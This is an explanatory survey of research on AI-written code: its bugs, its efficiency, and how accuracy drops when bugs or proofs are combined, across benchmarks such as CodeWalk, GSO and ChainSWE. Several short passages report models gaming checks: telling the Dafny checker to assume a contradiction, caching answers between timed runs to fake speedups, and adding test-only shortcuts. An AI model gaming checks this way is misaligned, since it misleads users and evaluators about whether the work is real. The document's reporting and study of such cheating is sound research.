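One common kind of bug comes from misreading the requirements. Sharifloo and colleagues found only one HumanEval task that all six models they tested failed. The function must decide whether some of the brackets in a string of square brackets, kept in order, form one complete pair inside another. For example, `[[]]` qualifies, but `[[]` does not. The models treated this as the familiar task of checking whether brackets balance. Their code returned "true" as soon as it found a pair inside an open bracket, without checking that the outer bracket closed.

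Other bugs appear only with unusual inputs, called edge cases. In one BigCodeBench-Hard task, a program had to convert all the files in a folder, and every model's code ignored files in subfolders. *PROBE* (2026), another test of code generation, found programs that read past the end of an array or calculated numbers too large for the space reserved for them. Small test inputs may not trigger these errors.

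A program can also be named after one algorithm but contain another. Union-find is a data structure that records which items belong to the same group, and path compression makes its later searches faster. Zhao and colleagues found that models sometimes left out path compression, and the proof still succeeded because the specification covered only the results. Some models also cheated by telling the proof checker to assume a contradiction, from which any statement follows. When a second model screened the accepted solutions for wrong algorithms and this kind of cheating, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate in Dafny fell from 55.8% to 40.3%.

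Small models can depart even further from the task. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, Adikari and Herath (2026) gave three of them 992 problems, with no chance to revise their code. The prompts prohibited hardcoded answers, but 38.4% of the methods did not compute the value they returned. Nearly all the methods had the required structure, but only 12.9% of the returned answers were correct.

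The remaining kind of bug breaks an invariant, a condition that must hold after every operation on a data structure. In a heap with the smallest item at the top, no item may be smaller than the item directly above it, its parent. The following function is meant to remove the item at position `i`, for example to cancel a waiting job:

```python
def remove_at(heap, i):
    last = heap.pop()          # take the last item off the list
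    if i < len(heap):
        heap[i] = last         # put it in the gap
        sift_down(heap, i)     # move it down past smaller items
```

If the replacement is too large for its new position, `sift_down` moves it down, but the function never moves it up if it is too small. Suppose the heap is [1, 10, 2, 11, 12, 4, 3], where 10 is the parent of 11, and the program removes the 11. The 3 takes its place and ends up below the 10, which breaks the invariant. If the program then repeatedly takes the top item, it gets 1, 2, 4 and then 3. A test that checked only the first two items would pass.

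Red-black trees are harder to keep consistent because one of their rules applies to the whole tree: every path from the top to the bottom must contain the same number of black nodes. Zhao and colleagues note that models can often prove a single rearrangement keeps nearby values in order, but struggle to prove that a complete insertion preserves this rule. None of these studies counts how often models' code breaks an invariant, so the evidence that invariants are a particular weakness comes from failed proofs and exercises done by hand.

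### Familiar problems with a change

Models have seen many solutions to textbook problems during training, so high scores may partly reflect memory. In *From Prompts to Performance* (2026), ChatGPT and Gemini were more reliable at writing a mergesort that runs on several processor cores than at writing a program to estimate π, which might seem simpler. The study suggests this is because so many mergesort programs have been written for introductory courses.

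A model is less likely to have memorized solutions to new problems, but new problems may also be harder. Claude Sonnet 4 failed about 1% of the HumanEval tasks, which date from 2021, and 31% of the LiveCodeBench tasks from 2025. But the reference solutions for LiveCodeBench are nearly five times as long, so the gap does not show how much the model relied on memorized solutions.

Changing one rule of a familiar problem is a better test. He et al. did this using a heap of points that each have several coordinates. The original rule broke ties by comparing the coordinates in order, as a dictionary orders words by their letters. When the researchers replaced it with a rule based on distance from the origin, o4-mini's score fell by more than 0.40. Calculating distances is also harder, which may explain part of the fall. But the researchers found that the model kept using dictionary order despite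 the instruction, and its reply when they asked confirmed that this was its default assumption.

Unfamiliar wording had a similar effect, even when the models could write and run code. In a story about a network of tunnels, they recognised a link when the text said that a tunnel "links" two places, but missed it when the text said that couriers often travelled through the tunnel connecting them. The newest model He and colleagues tested was GPT-5, from August 2025, and later models may handle such changes better.

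A model's memory of standard code helps a programmer who needs an ordinary mergesort, since a correct program works whether or not the model recalled it. Memory becomes a risk when the programmer needs a slightly different algorithm, because the model may write the usual version, which can look right and give the right answer for many inputs, as the bracket programs did.

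## How efficient are the algorithms that models write?

A correct program can take far longer, or use far more memory, than it needs to. When nobody asks for speed, models' code is usually slower than the best human code. Models do better when they start from a working program and can time each change they make. On such tasks, the strongest agents of 2026 match or beat a human expert's improvement about half the time.

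### What makes code inefficient

The most serious inefficiency is a worse time complexity than the task requires, because the waste grows with the input. When the input doubles, an O(n) program takes twice as long and an O(n²) program takes four times as long. A program can also use too much memory, for example by loading a whole file to add up its numbers when it could read one line at a time and keep a running total. Two programs with the same time complexity can still differ in speed. In Python, a hand-written loop and the built-in `sum` both add up a list in O(n) steps, but `sum` is faster because its loop runs in compiled code.

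In the 2022 Copilot study, two researchers judged complexity by reading the code. *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) automated this step with software that runs a program on increasingly large inputs and finds the formula, such as n or n², that best fits the running times. It does the same for memory. The results matched human judgment for 84% of programs on time and 82% on memory. Some formulas are hard to tell apart. For example, when the input grows from 1,000 to 2,000 items, the running time doubles for an O(n) program and rises by a factor of about 2.2 for an O(n log n) program.

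Researchers usually compare implementations by dividing the running time of a human's program by the running time of the model's. *EffiBench-X* (Qing, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also records peak memory and memory use added up over time, so that holding a gigabyte for a minute counts for more than holding it for a second.

Ordinary unit tests miss all these problems because their inputs are small. With ten items, even an inefficient program finishes almost instantly and uses little memory. Tests designed to measure speed can have the same weakness. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) suggests that the inputs in common benchmarks may be too easy to reveal differences in running time.

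### Removing duplicates from a list

For the student assignment on removing duplicates, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues print three nearly identical suggestions from Copilot. All three work like this:

```python
def remove_extras(lst):
    new_lst = []
    for item in lst:
        if item not in new_lst:
            new_lst.append(item)
    return new_lst
```

To check whether an item is already in `new_lst`, Python compares it with the kept items one at a time until it finds a match or reaches the end. A faster version also puts the kept items in a set. A set calculates a number, called a hash, from each item and uses it to go almost directly to the place where that item would be:

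```python
def remove_extras(lst):
    seen = set()
    new_lst = []
    for item in lst:
        if item not in seen:
            seen.add(item)
            new_lst.append(item)
    return new_lst
```

Given [3, 1, 3, 7, 1, 9, 7, 2, 3, 5], both versions return [3, 1, 7, 9, 2, 5]. The first makes 22 comparisons and the second makes 10 lookups, a difference too small to notice.

If all n items are distinct, Copilot's version makes no comparisons for the first item, one for the second, and so on up to n − 1 for the last. The total is n(n − 1)/2, or about 5 billion for 100,000 items. The version with a set makes 100,000 lookups. If a comparison takes 10 nanoseconds and a lookup takes ten times as long, Copilot's version needs about 50 seconds and the version with a set needs about a hundredth of a second.

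The set version is not always better, because it takes extra memory and requires items that Python can hash. It works for numbers and strings but fails if the items are themselves lists, which Copilot's version handles correctly. Copilot's version is also fast enough when the list has few distinct values. With 100,000 items but only ten distinct values, it makes at most a million comparisons.

### Code written without a request for speed

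Qing and colleagues gave models 623 recent problems from programming competitions, in six languages, and compared the results with the fastest human solutions they had collected. A model's score on each problem was the human solution's running time divided by the running time of the model's program, capped at 100%. Wrong programs scored 0. The best model, Qwen3-32B, averaged about 62%.

A model that matched the experts on 62% of the problems and failed the rest would also score 62%, so the 62% score does not mean that the model's correct programs ran at 62% of the experts' speed. The models did better in Python, Ruby and JavaScript than in Java, C++ and Go.

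*DSEffi-Bench* (2026), which covers data-science tasks, scores efficiency separately for programs that pass the tests. The human solutions scored 86.6%, and the highest-scoring model, Kimi-K2.5, scored 73.6%. However, Kimi-K2.5 solved only 40.2% of the tasks, the fewest of any leading model. If those were the easier tasks, its score may overstate its efficiency.

The newer models tested in *PerfArena* also differed in how fast their code ran. The slowest model's correct LeetCode solutions took, on average, 1.6 times as long to run as the code they were compared with. A gap of that size is more typical of a slower implementation than of a worse time complexity, which can make a program thousands of times slower on large inputs.

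*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reviews earlier benchmarks, including one in which larger models did not reliably write faster code. Recent models also have trouble with problems where it is difficult to choose an algorithm. *FrontierOR* (2026) tested models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on large optimization problems, in which a program must find the best solution among an enormous number of possibilities. The leading models' programs ran without crashing 98% to 99% of the time, but the main difficulty was still solving the problems correctly at full scale. The causes of slowness included poor search strategies and badly chosen stopping rules.

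### Meeting a complexity target

A programmer can also ask for a particular complexity, such as O(n log n) time. Chambon and colleagues tested whether 14 models could meet such requests on 311 competition problems, using human solutions to establish which complexities were possible. Llama 3.1 Nemotron-Ultra solved 80.0% of the problems when any correct program counted. Its success rate fell to 33.5% when the program also had to meet a stated time complexity, and was 51.8% for targets that matched the most efficient human solutions.

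The models did worse on the other targets because they tended to write the efficient solution even when the prompt asked for a slower one. This tendency has little practical importance, since hardly anyone needs a deliberately slow program, but it helps explain why the best model met every time target for only 6.5% of problems. The 51.8% figure is more relevant to ordinary programming, although errors in the automatic measurement may have made it too low or too high.

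The models were also poor at judging the complexity of existing code. The best model correctly stated the time complexity of the most efficient human solutions for 75.4% of the problems, while always answering O(n) would have scored 68.5%. The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Speeding up existing programs

*GSO*, by Shetty, Jain and colleagues, collects 102 speed improvements that human developers made to ten codebases. For each one, an agent receives the code from before the improvement and a script to speed up. According to Epoch AI's *GSO* page, the agent must preserve the program's behavior and achieve at least 95% of the human speedup. If the developer made the script ten times as fast, the agent must make it at least 9.5 times as fast.

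Some of these tasks require a better algorithm. The image library Pillow took O(n²) steps to count the images in a TIFF file because it loaded them one by one. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote code that jumped from each image's entry to the next without loading the image. This took O(n) steps and made the program about 4.2 times as fast.

Each model that Shetty and colleagues tested succeeded on fewer than 5% of the tasks in a single attempt. Scores then rose quickly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 27.8%, GPT-5.5 at 40.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.1%. GSO (2025), an update on the benchmark, reports that the newer models explored more and seemed to consider algorithmic complexity before they changed the code.

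In *SWE-fficiency*, Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) used 498 similar tasks from nine Python libraries. They divided each agent's speedup by the expert's, so a ratio of 1 means the speedups were equal. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.225 but beat the expert on 43% of the tasks.

The two results are compatible because the average is a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to very low values. An agent that equals the expert on 497 of 498 tasks and gets the minimum ratio of 0.001 on the other would have a harmonic mean of 498/(497 + 1,000), or about 0.33.

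Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, found that the ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in an agent's score. They recalculated the scores, setting every ratio below 0.5 to 0.5 so that a few failures could not dominate.

| Model | Official score | Recalculated score | Median ratio | Tasks where it beat the expert |
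|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.155 | 0.952 | 1.006 | 258 of 498 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 0.944 | 1.004 | 259 of 498 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 | 0.904 | 0.986 | 212 of 498 |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 0.867 | 0.950 | 228 of 498 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.031 | 0.613 | 0.497 | 38 of 498 |

The median ratios show that the best agents typically match the expert. But the recalculated scores are lenient, because they count a change that breaks the program as achieving half the expert's speedup. Claude Opus 4.5's changes failed the correctness tests on 9% of the tasks, and GPT-5.2's on 11%.

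When agents fell short, they had often worked on the wrong part of the program. Ma and colleagues found that more than 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the models never edited. Models also tended to stop after the first measurable gain and to add shortcuts for special cases. In one task from pandas, a library for handling tables of data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a shortcut for data with no missing values and made the program 2.3 times as fast. The expert made the program 20.5 times as fast by avoiding a slow data conversion.

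### Why agents can match experts on these tasks

Agents look better on GSO and SWE-fficiency than on competition problems, partly because the standard of comparison is different. Qing and colleagues compared models' solutions to competition problems with the fastest human solution they had collected, whereas GSO and SWE-fficiency use one change by a project's developers, who may have left room for further gains.

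The agents also work under better conditions, because they have a number to improve, can run the code, and can try again. Models have the same advantages in AlgoTune, a set of 154 tasks. According to Epoch AI, the model repeatedly edits, times and checks a program to make it faster than code from established libraries.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PerfAgent*, tested how much these conditions matter. They gave an agent using GPT-5.1 a summary from a profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time. Whenever the agent submitted a change, their software ran the relevant tests, measured the speed and prompted the agent to improve the code further, for up to five rounds. The software kept the fastest correct version. The agent matched the expert on 39.2% of GSO tasks, compared with 19.6% for a standard agent using the same model. On 100 SWE-fficiency tasks, the figures were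 74% and 26%.

In one task, the agent had to speed up text replacement in NumPy, a library for numerical computing. Its first two submissions made the program 1.4 and then 2.4 times as fast. The profiler showed that the program still spent much of its time creating a separate object for each piece of text. The agent then wrote a function in C, which brought the speedup to 5.6 times and, after another correction, 5.9 times. The standard agent stopped at its first improvement.

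Extra attempts explain some of the gain. Deng and colleagues also ran the standard agent five times per task and chose the best result using the benchmark's hidden tests, which an ordinary user would not have. This raised its share to 26.5% on GSO and 68% on SWE-fficiency. Independent attempts therefore accounted for most of the improvement on SWE-fficiency, while feedback accounted for more of it on GSO. Giving an agent only instructions for using a profiler did not help on GSO, where the agent matched the expert on 16.7% of tasks.

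Different agents also succeed on different tasks. Chen, Sun and colleagues examined 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks on which the expert's improvement held up on four types of computer. At least one of ten agents matched or beat the expert on 384 of them. This figure is optimistic because it takes the best of ten results after the fact.

Agents can also cheat to reach a measurable target. Deng and colleagues gave an agent only timing feedback, averaged over repeated runs. It appeared to match the expert on 62 of the 100 SWE-fficiency tasks, but 18 of those results were cheats. In most of these, the agent saved information from one run, such as the answer, and reused it in later ones. When the researchers timed only the first run, the number of cheats fell to three. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) likewise found that a large speedup could come from a measurement error or a shortcut that worked only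 for the test.

### When a slow algorithm matters

A slow algorithm does little harm if the input always stays small. Copilot's version needs at most 190 comparisons to remove duplicates from a list of 20 settings, and its code is slightly simpler. Speed matters more when the input can grow, when users are waiting, or when outsiders can send a very long list to slow a service down.

Even a modestly slower implementation can waste a lot of electricity and money if the program runs often enough. The efficiency of AI-generated code affects a growing amount of software. According to *PerfArena*, Google reports that the AI-generated share of its new code rose from more than 25% in late 2024 to 75% in 2026.

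To notice a slow algorithm, a reviewer needs to know things that the code may not show, such as how large the input can become, how many distinct values it can have and how quickly the result is needed. The reviewer also has to know how long common operations take. The lines `if item not in new_lst` and `if item not in seen` look almost the same, but the first searches a list and the second searches a set. Copilot's version has only one visible loop, so a reviewer who counted loops would wrongly conclude that it takes O(n) steps.

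A simple check is to time the code on a large input and then on one twice as large. If the time roughly quadruples, the algorithm probably takes O(n²) steps. The input has to trigger the slow behavior, though, and a list of 100,000 items with ten distinct values would not trigger it in Copilot's version. Choosing such inputs is hard for models too. When Ma and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash the experts' improvements and asked it to write scripts to demonstrate the speedup, 47% of its scripts showed no significant gain.

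*How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (2025) found that project maintainers rejected AI agents' pull requests (proposed code changes) more often when the changes were meant to improve performance. The study suggests that maintainers may distrust such changes or find them hard to verify, but it did not measure whether the changes made the programs faster.

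## How much does accuracy fall when several parts must work together?

Accuracy falls as the number of parts grows. In tests of repairing bugs and proving code correct, the strongest models' accuracy falls more than independent errors would explain. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, fixed all 200 bugs in one test when it worked on them one at a time, but completed only 78.6% of tasks that combined three bugs. It proved 94% of single functions correct, 35% of chains of three, and no chains of ten. Other published drops in accuracy are harder to interpret because the combined task was itself harder or its tests depended on details that the prompt left out.

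### A function that calls another

*HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) pairs each problem in HumanEval and MBPP with a harder one whose solution has to call the solution to the original. The model receives both descriptions together and writes both functions. For example, one original problem is to find all the prefixes of a string, so that "abc" gives "a", "ab" and "abc". The harder problem is to find the prefixes of every string in a list.

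The language model DeepSeek-V2.5 drafted the new problems and their solutions. Only 64.0% of its draft solutions for HumanEval Pro worked at first, and the researchers corrected the rest by hand. They then tested more than twenty models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table shows the share of problems that each of five models solved. In the "with example" columns, the prompt included an example.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval Pro | HumanEval Pro, with example | MBPP | MBPP Pro | MBPP Pro, with example |
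|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 97.6% | 76.2% | 84.8% | 93.9% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 75.0% | 77.4% | 86.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.1% | 72.6% | 79.9% | 91.0% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% | 89.4% | 71.4% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 92.7% | 70.1% | 80.5% | 90.2% | 69.8% | 77.5% |

Without the example, these models lost between 13 and 26 percentage points. On 57 harder problems that use external libraries, the losses were similar or larger for most of the leading models. For instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 73.7% to 50.9%.

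These falls do not isolate the effect of combining functions, because the harder problem requires new code as well as a call to the original function. Yu and colleagues did not measure how often a model could write that new code when it already had a correct original function. Without that figure, there is no baseline for the accuracy expected if success on the two parts were independent.

Some failures came from wrong guesses about the input, as with the birthdays in the 2022 Copilot study. One problem described "a list of cones with their respective radii and heights" and asked for their total and average volume. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's program called its own volume function correctly but treated each cone as a pair of numbers. It crashed because the tests supplied dictionaries, in which each number has a label. GPT-4o's solution to another problem crashed because the test used a two-dimensional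 array whose rows had different lengths (eight, seven and five numbers).

The effect of the added example fits this explanation. With the example, o1-mini regained 8.6 of the 21.4 points it had lost on HumanEval Pro and half of those it had lost on MBPP Pro. The example may have helped more by showing the model what the input looks like than by showing it how to combine functions, although the scores alone do not distinguish these two effects.

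Other failures were the models' own mistakes. Of o1-mini's 39 failures on HumanEval Pro, 27 were wrong answers and eight involved a name the program had never defined. A small Qwen model wrote correct code for the prefix problem but didn't give the function the name used in the prompt, so the tests could not call it.

### Whole classes

The methods of a class share data, so one method can leave the data in a state that another cannot use. According to *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), seven models had high pass rates on ClassEval, an early benchmark of synthetic classes, but did far worse on classes from real projects. They did about equally badly on real code from before and after their training cutoffs, so having seen the code during training seems to have made little difference.

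The study attributes the gap to the kind of task, since real classes involve complicated type checks, external systems and links to other components. It also acknowledges that the models may have done badly because they were not given the rest of the repository. A human programmer would also struggle to write a class without seeing the code around it. The result is therefore weak evidence about combining methods, but it shows that a high score on self-contained classes is a poor guide to performance on real projects.

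### Contracts that must fit together

In a more demanding test, models receive correct code for several functions and must write the missing contracts so that a computer can prove the whole program correct. For *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) built 400 programs in the Dafny language, each with two to five functions. In 300 programs, each function passes its result to the next. The other 100 have more complicated call patterns.

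An early version of the study (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a correct function, `digitSum`, whose contract did not guarantee a result of at least 0. The next function accepted only numbers of 0 or more. Dafny checks such a call using the contract of `digitSum`, not its code, so the proof failed even though both functions worked. The researchers attributed 39.2% of a sample of 900 failures to fragile contracts of this kind.

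With eight attempts at each chain of functions, the best model succeeded on 2% of the chains, and most models succeeded on fewer than 1%. On earlier benchmarks of single functions, models had succeeded more than 58% of the time. If a model had a 58% chance of success on each function, independent of the others, it would succeed on about 7% of the longest chains, which have five functions. The models' overall success rates were lower than that.

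The comparison exaggerates the effect of combining functions, though. The researchers deliberately chose functions with complicated branching, and models tested on DafnyBench, one of the earlier benchmarks, had to restore hints inside the code instead of writing contracts. DafnyBench scores have also risen since then. *AxDafny* (2026), an agent that repeatedly revises a proof, completed 92.7% of the benchmark's 782 tasks using Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 2025 version of Xu and colleagues' study used older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made separate attempts instead of revising one proof. The 2% figure may therefore be well below what a current agent could achieve.

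### How CodeWalk combines problems

CodeWalk, the benchmark by Fang and colleagues, gives a cleaner comparison because it builds combined tasks from problems that also work as separate tasks. A program picks one problem at random, then repeatedly adds another that is linked to one already in the group. Two bugs are linked if their official fixes change the same file, and two functions are linked if their types match.

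A group becomes a task only if it passes two checks. First, every part must still be unsolved, because the version of the repository that contains one bug may not yet contain another. Second, a reference solution, usually all the official solutions applied together, must pass the same tests or proof checker that will grade the models. This rules out impossible tasks. In bug repair, 25% of candidate pairs and 11% of candidate groups of three passed both checks. No language model is used to build or check the tasks.

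The benchmark has four settings:

- In bug repair, an agent has to make a repository's failing tests pass by fixing one, two or three bugs.
- In proof completion, a model receives a chain of functions in the Rust language and adds the contracts and other notes that a proof checker called Verus needs.
- In complexity analysis, a model reads a chain of Python functions and names the time complexity of the whole program, choosing from seven options.
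- In clone equivalence, a model reads two chains of Java methods and decides whether they always give the same results.

Fang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that anyone can download. They used 80 to 200 tasks for each combination of setting and number of parts.

| Setting | Model | 1 part | 2 parts | 3 parts | 10 parts |
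|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 86.5% | 78.6% | not tested |
| Bug repair | Kimi K3 | 82.0% | 61.5% | 43.5% | not tested |
| Bug repair | Qwen3.5-9B | 43.5% | 17.5% | 6.5% | not tested |
| Proof completion | GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.0% | 69.0% | 35.0% | 0.0% |
| Proof completion | Kimi K3 | 87.9% | 69.6% | 57.9% | 0.0% |
| Proof completion | Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
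| Complexity analysis | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 65.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Complexity analysis | Kimi K3 | 63.8% | 60.0% | 48.8% | 38.8% |
| Complexity analysis | Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8% | 3.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Clone equivalence | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 90.2% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Clone equivalence | Kimi K3 | 95.3% | 87.8% | 90.5% | 73.3% |
| Clone equivalence | Qwen3.5-9B | 79.1% | 57.3% | 50.0% | 10.8% |

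Across its four settings, the benchmark measures how well models repair, prove and judge existing code, not how well they write a new program from a description. A model could be better or worse at combining functions it designed itself. Models newer than these three have also appeared since October 2026.

### Several bugs at once

The models differ clearly when their results are compared with the independence baseline. The next table makes this comparison for bug repair and proof completion. It leaves out Qwen3.5-9B's proofs because that model could prove very few single functions.

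| Setting | Model | 2 parts, baseline | 2 parts, actual | 3 parts, baseline | 3 parts, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 86.5% | 100% | 78.6% |
| Bug repair | Kimi K3 | 67% | 61.5% | 55% | 43.5% |
| Bug repair | Qwen3.5-9B | 19% | 17.5% | 8% | 6.5% |
| Proof completion | GPT-5.6 Sol | 88% | 69.0% | 83% | 35.0% |
| Proof completion | Kimi K3 | 77% | 69.6% | 68% | 57.9% |

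Qwen3.5-9B repaired almost as many combined tasks as its single-bug score predicts. When it failed, it was usually because it could not fix the individual bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed all the individual bugs it attempted, so something about the combination must have caused its failures on combined tasks.

Luck on the single bugs cannot explain the gap. A model with a true success rate of 98.5% would fix 200 bugs in a row only about 5% of the time, and even that rate would give a baseline of 96% for three bugs. The comparison assumes that the 200 single bugs were about as hard as those in the combined tasks, which included bugs that the models had not attempted on their own.

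Accuracy per task falls more than accuracy per bug because a task counts as solved only if every bug in it is fixed. If GPT-5.6 Sol left one bug unfixed in each task it failed, it fixed about 93% of the individual bugs in both the two-bug and the three-bug tasks. If it sometimes left more than one unfixed, the figure is lower.

Fang and colleagues also counted interference errors in combined tasks where the model had attempted each bug on its own. These errors made up all of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, 39% of Kimi K3's and 8% of Qwen3.5-9B's. The researchers conclude that combining bugs is the main cause of failure specifically for models that can fix the bugs individually.

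To some extent, these shares follow from the definition. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed every bug presented alone, so any failure on a combined task had to count as an interference error. Qwen3.5-9B failed to fix so many bugs presented alone that few of its failures on combined tasks could count as interference errors. If the published shares hold for all 368 combined tasks, interference errors occurred in about 17% of those tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, 18% for Kimi K3 and 7% for Qwen3.5-9B. By this measure, the two stronger models were about equally prone to interference.

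An interference error also does not necessarily mean that one repair damaged another, because the agent had to infer the number and nature of the bugs from the failing tests. The agent had the same limits of 100 turns, $1.50 and 25 minutes whether it faced three bugs or one. Fang and colleagues do not report how many repair runs reached a limit. A developer who sent the agent three separate bug reports and gave it more time might well see a smaller fall in accuracy.

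However, the scoring was lenient. A repair counted as correct if the listed tests passed, even if it broke something else in the repository.

### Chains of proofs

Accuracy falls most on the proof tasks. In one task, the first function takes the last letter of each word in a list, and the second checks whether any of those letters is a "z". Given "az" and "by", the first function returns "z" and "y", and the second returns "true". The model is given the complete code and has to write a contract for each function. The first contract must guarantee that the output contains exactly the last letters of the words. Without this guarantee, Verus cannot prove that the chain is correct.

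In 55% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed proofs with two functions and 70% of those with three, Verus found errors both in the code that connects the functions and elsewhere in the program. With ten functions, the baseline predicts a success rate of 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 28% for Kimi K3, but neither completed any tasks. Verus accepted 19 of GPT-5.6 Sol's ten-function programs, but all 19 left out required parts of the specification, so Verus had proved only a simplified fragment of the task.

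How steeply accuracy falls depends on the model. Kimi K3 proved fewer single functions than GPT-5.6 Sol but completed more of the three-function chains (57.9%, compared with 35.0%). Kimi K3's results were only about ten points below the baseline.

How much accuracy falls probably depends on the tools as well. The models worked within AutoVerus, software that sends a failed proof back for correction up to ten times. The limit was the same for a chain of ten functions as for a single function, and all of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed proofs of two and three functions reached it. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), which used other agents, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of 849 proof tasks from nine Rust projects, taking about 15 minutes and $13.70 per task. This shows that a zero on CodeWalk's longest chains is not a general limit on what models can prove about large programs, but it doesn't show how much accuracy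 falls with each added function, because the tasks were not chains of a controlled length.

### Complexity and equivalence

The complexity tasks depend on the size of what each function passes to the next. The following two functions are a simple case:

```python
def square(n):
    return n * n

def add_up(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(n):
        total += i
    return total
```

`square(n)` takes a constant number of steps and `add_up(n)` takes O(n), but `add_up(square(n))` takes O(n²) because the loop runs n² times. For n = 1,000, that is a million repetitions instead of a thousand. If `square` were replaced by a function that returns the number of digits in n, the loop would run only four times.

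CodeWalk keeps only chains like these, where the complexity of the whole chain differs from that of its slowest function. A model therefore has to work out how large each function's output is, rather than just find the slowest function and ignore the rest. A mistake about one output makes the input size wrong for every later function.

GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 68.8% on single functions to 35.0% on chains of ten, and Kimi K3's fell from 63.8% to 38.8%. If a model had to judge all ten functions correctly and its errors were independent, the expected scores would be only about 2% and 1%. Those baselines are a poor comparison here because a model can misjudge one function and still name the right complexity for the whole program, and a random guess among the seven options is right about 14% of the time. The results show that longer chains are harder, but not that combining functions causes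 additional errors.

The models also had to answer without running any code. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 53.8% to 3.8% because it nearly always ran out of time before answering.

In clone equivalence, the two strong models increasingly reported differences that did not exist as the number of method pairs in a task grew. Half of the tasks contained one pair of methods that behaved differently from each other, and GPT-5.6 Sol detected the difference in 98.8% of these tasks even with ten pairs. When all ten pairs were equivalent, its accuracy was only 45.8%, down from 97.7% for a single pair. If errors on each pair were independent, it would have been about 79%. Kimi K3's accuracy on ten equivalent pairs was 51.3%.

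### Bugs fixed one after another

Developers usually fix bugs in sequence, and each repair starts from the code the last one left. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 chains of related bugs from 54 Python projects. Nearly all the chains contain three bugs. The paper includes only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, could fix more than half of the bugs when each started from correct code.

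Seven models attempted every chain in two main ways. In one, the researchers applied the developers' official fixes for all earlier bugs before the agent started the next one. In the other, the agent had to build on its own earlier repairs. The average success rate per bug was 58.9% with the official fixes and 36.5% with the agent's own. The following results are averages over three ways of managing the agent's conversation history.

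| Model | Earlier repairs by | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Developers | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | The agent | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Developers | 60.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The agent | 60.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Developers | 60.1% | 63.9% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | The agent | 59.8% | 36.1% | 19.6% |

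When the earlier code was correct, agents succeeded more often on later bugs in the chain, so the fall must come from their own earlier work rather than from harder bugs. With the simplest way of managing the history, 48% of failures on the second and third bugs were on bugs that the same model could fix when it started from the official code. Jin and colleagues call these failures chain errors.

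The researchers traced many chain errors to a single file and found that agents had changed too little about nine times as often as too much. In a chain from MONAI, a library for medical imaging, the official fix changed five files. The agent changed only the two named in the bug report, and a later test failed even though the agent's next repair was right. In a chain from amaranth, a tool for designing hardware, the agent changed too much. It rewrote three files unrelated to the bug. The next bug involved two of those files, and all eight tests for that bug failed.

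The agent is not always at fault when it changes too little. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a later test may depend on something in the official fix that nobody could have worked out from the earlier bug report. A repair can then be correct for its own bug and still cause the agent to fail the later test. The researchers think this affects only a small portion of the failures, but they don't give a number.

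The results for whole chains suggest that successful repairs rarely caused later ones to fail. The agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when they built on the official fixes and in 17.0% when they built on their own, a much smaller difference than the one for individual bugs. When GPT-5.5 built on its own work and fixed the third bug, it had usually fixed the first two as well. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from failed repairs, which left later ones to build on faulty code.

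Letting the agent keep its conversation from one bug to the next barely changed the average share of bugs fixed, which rose from 36.5% to 36.9%. GPT-5.5 was the exception, rising from 42.2% to 46.8%.

Overall success is similar when the steps are larger. In *SWE-Chain* (2026), agents upgraded software packages through a series of releases, building on their own changes each time. They met an average of 44.8% of the requirements across nine combinations of models and tools. Without a comparable figure for separate upgrades, this average does not show how much working in sequence reduced the agents' success.

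### Dozens of bugs in one run

The CodeWalk agents had to work out what was wrong as well as repair it. Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) separated these two difficulties in *SWE-sweep*. They collected repositories that each contained many known bugs at once. In one experiment, they varied what the agent knew about 684 bugs in 20 repositories, an average of 34 per repository. GPT-5.6 Luna is much cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family.

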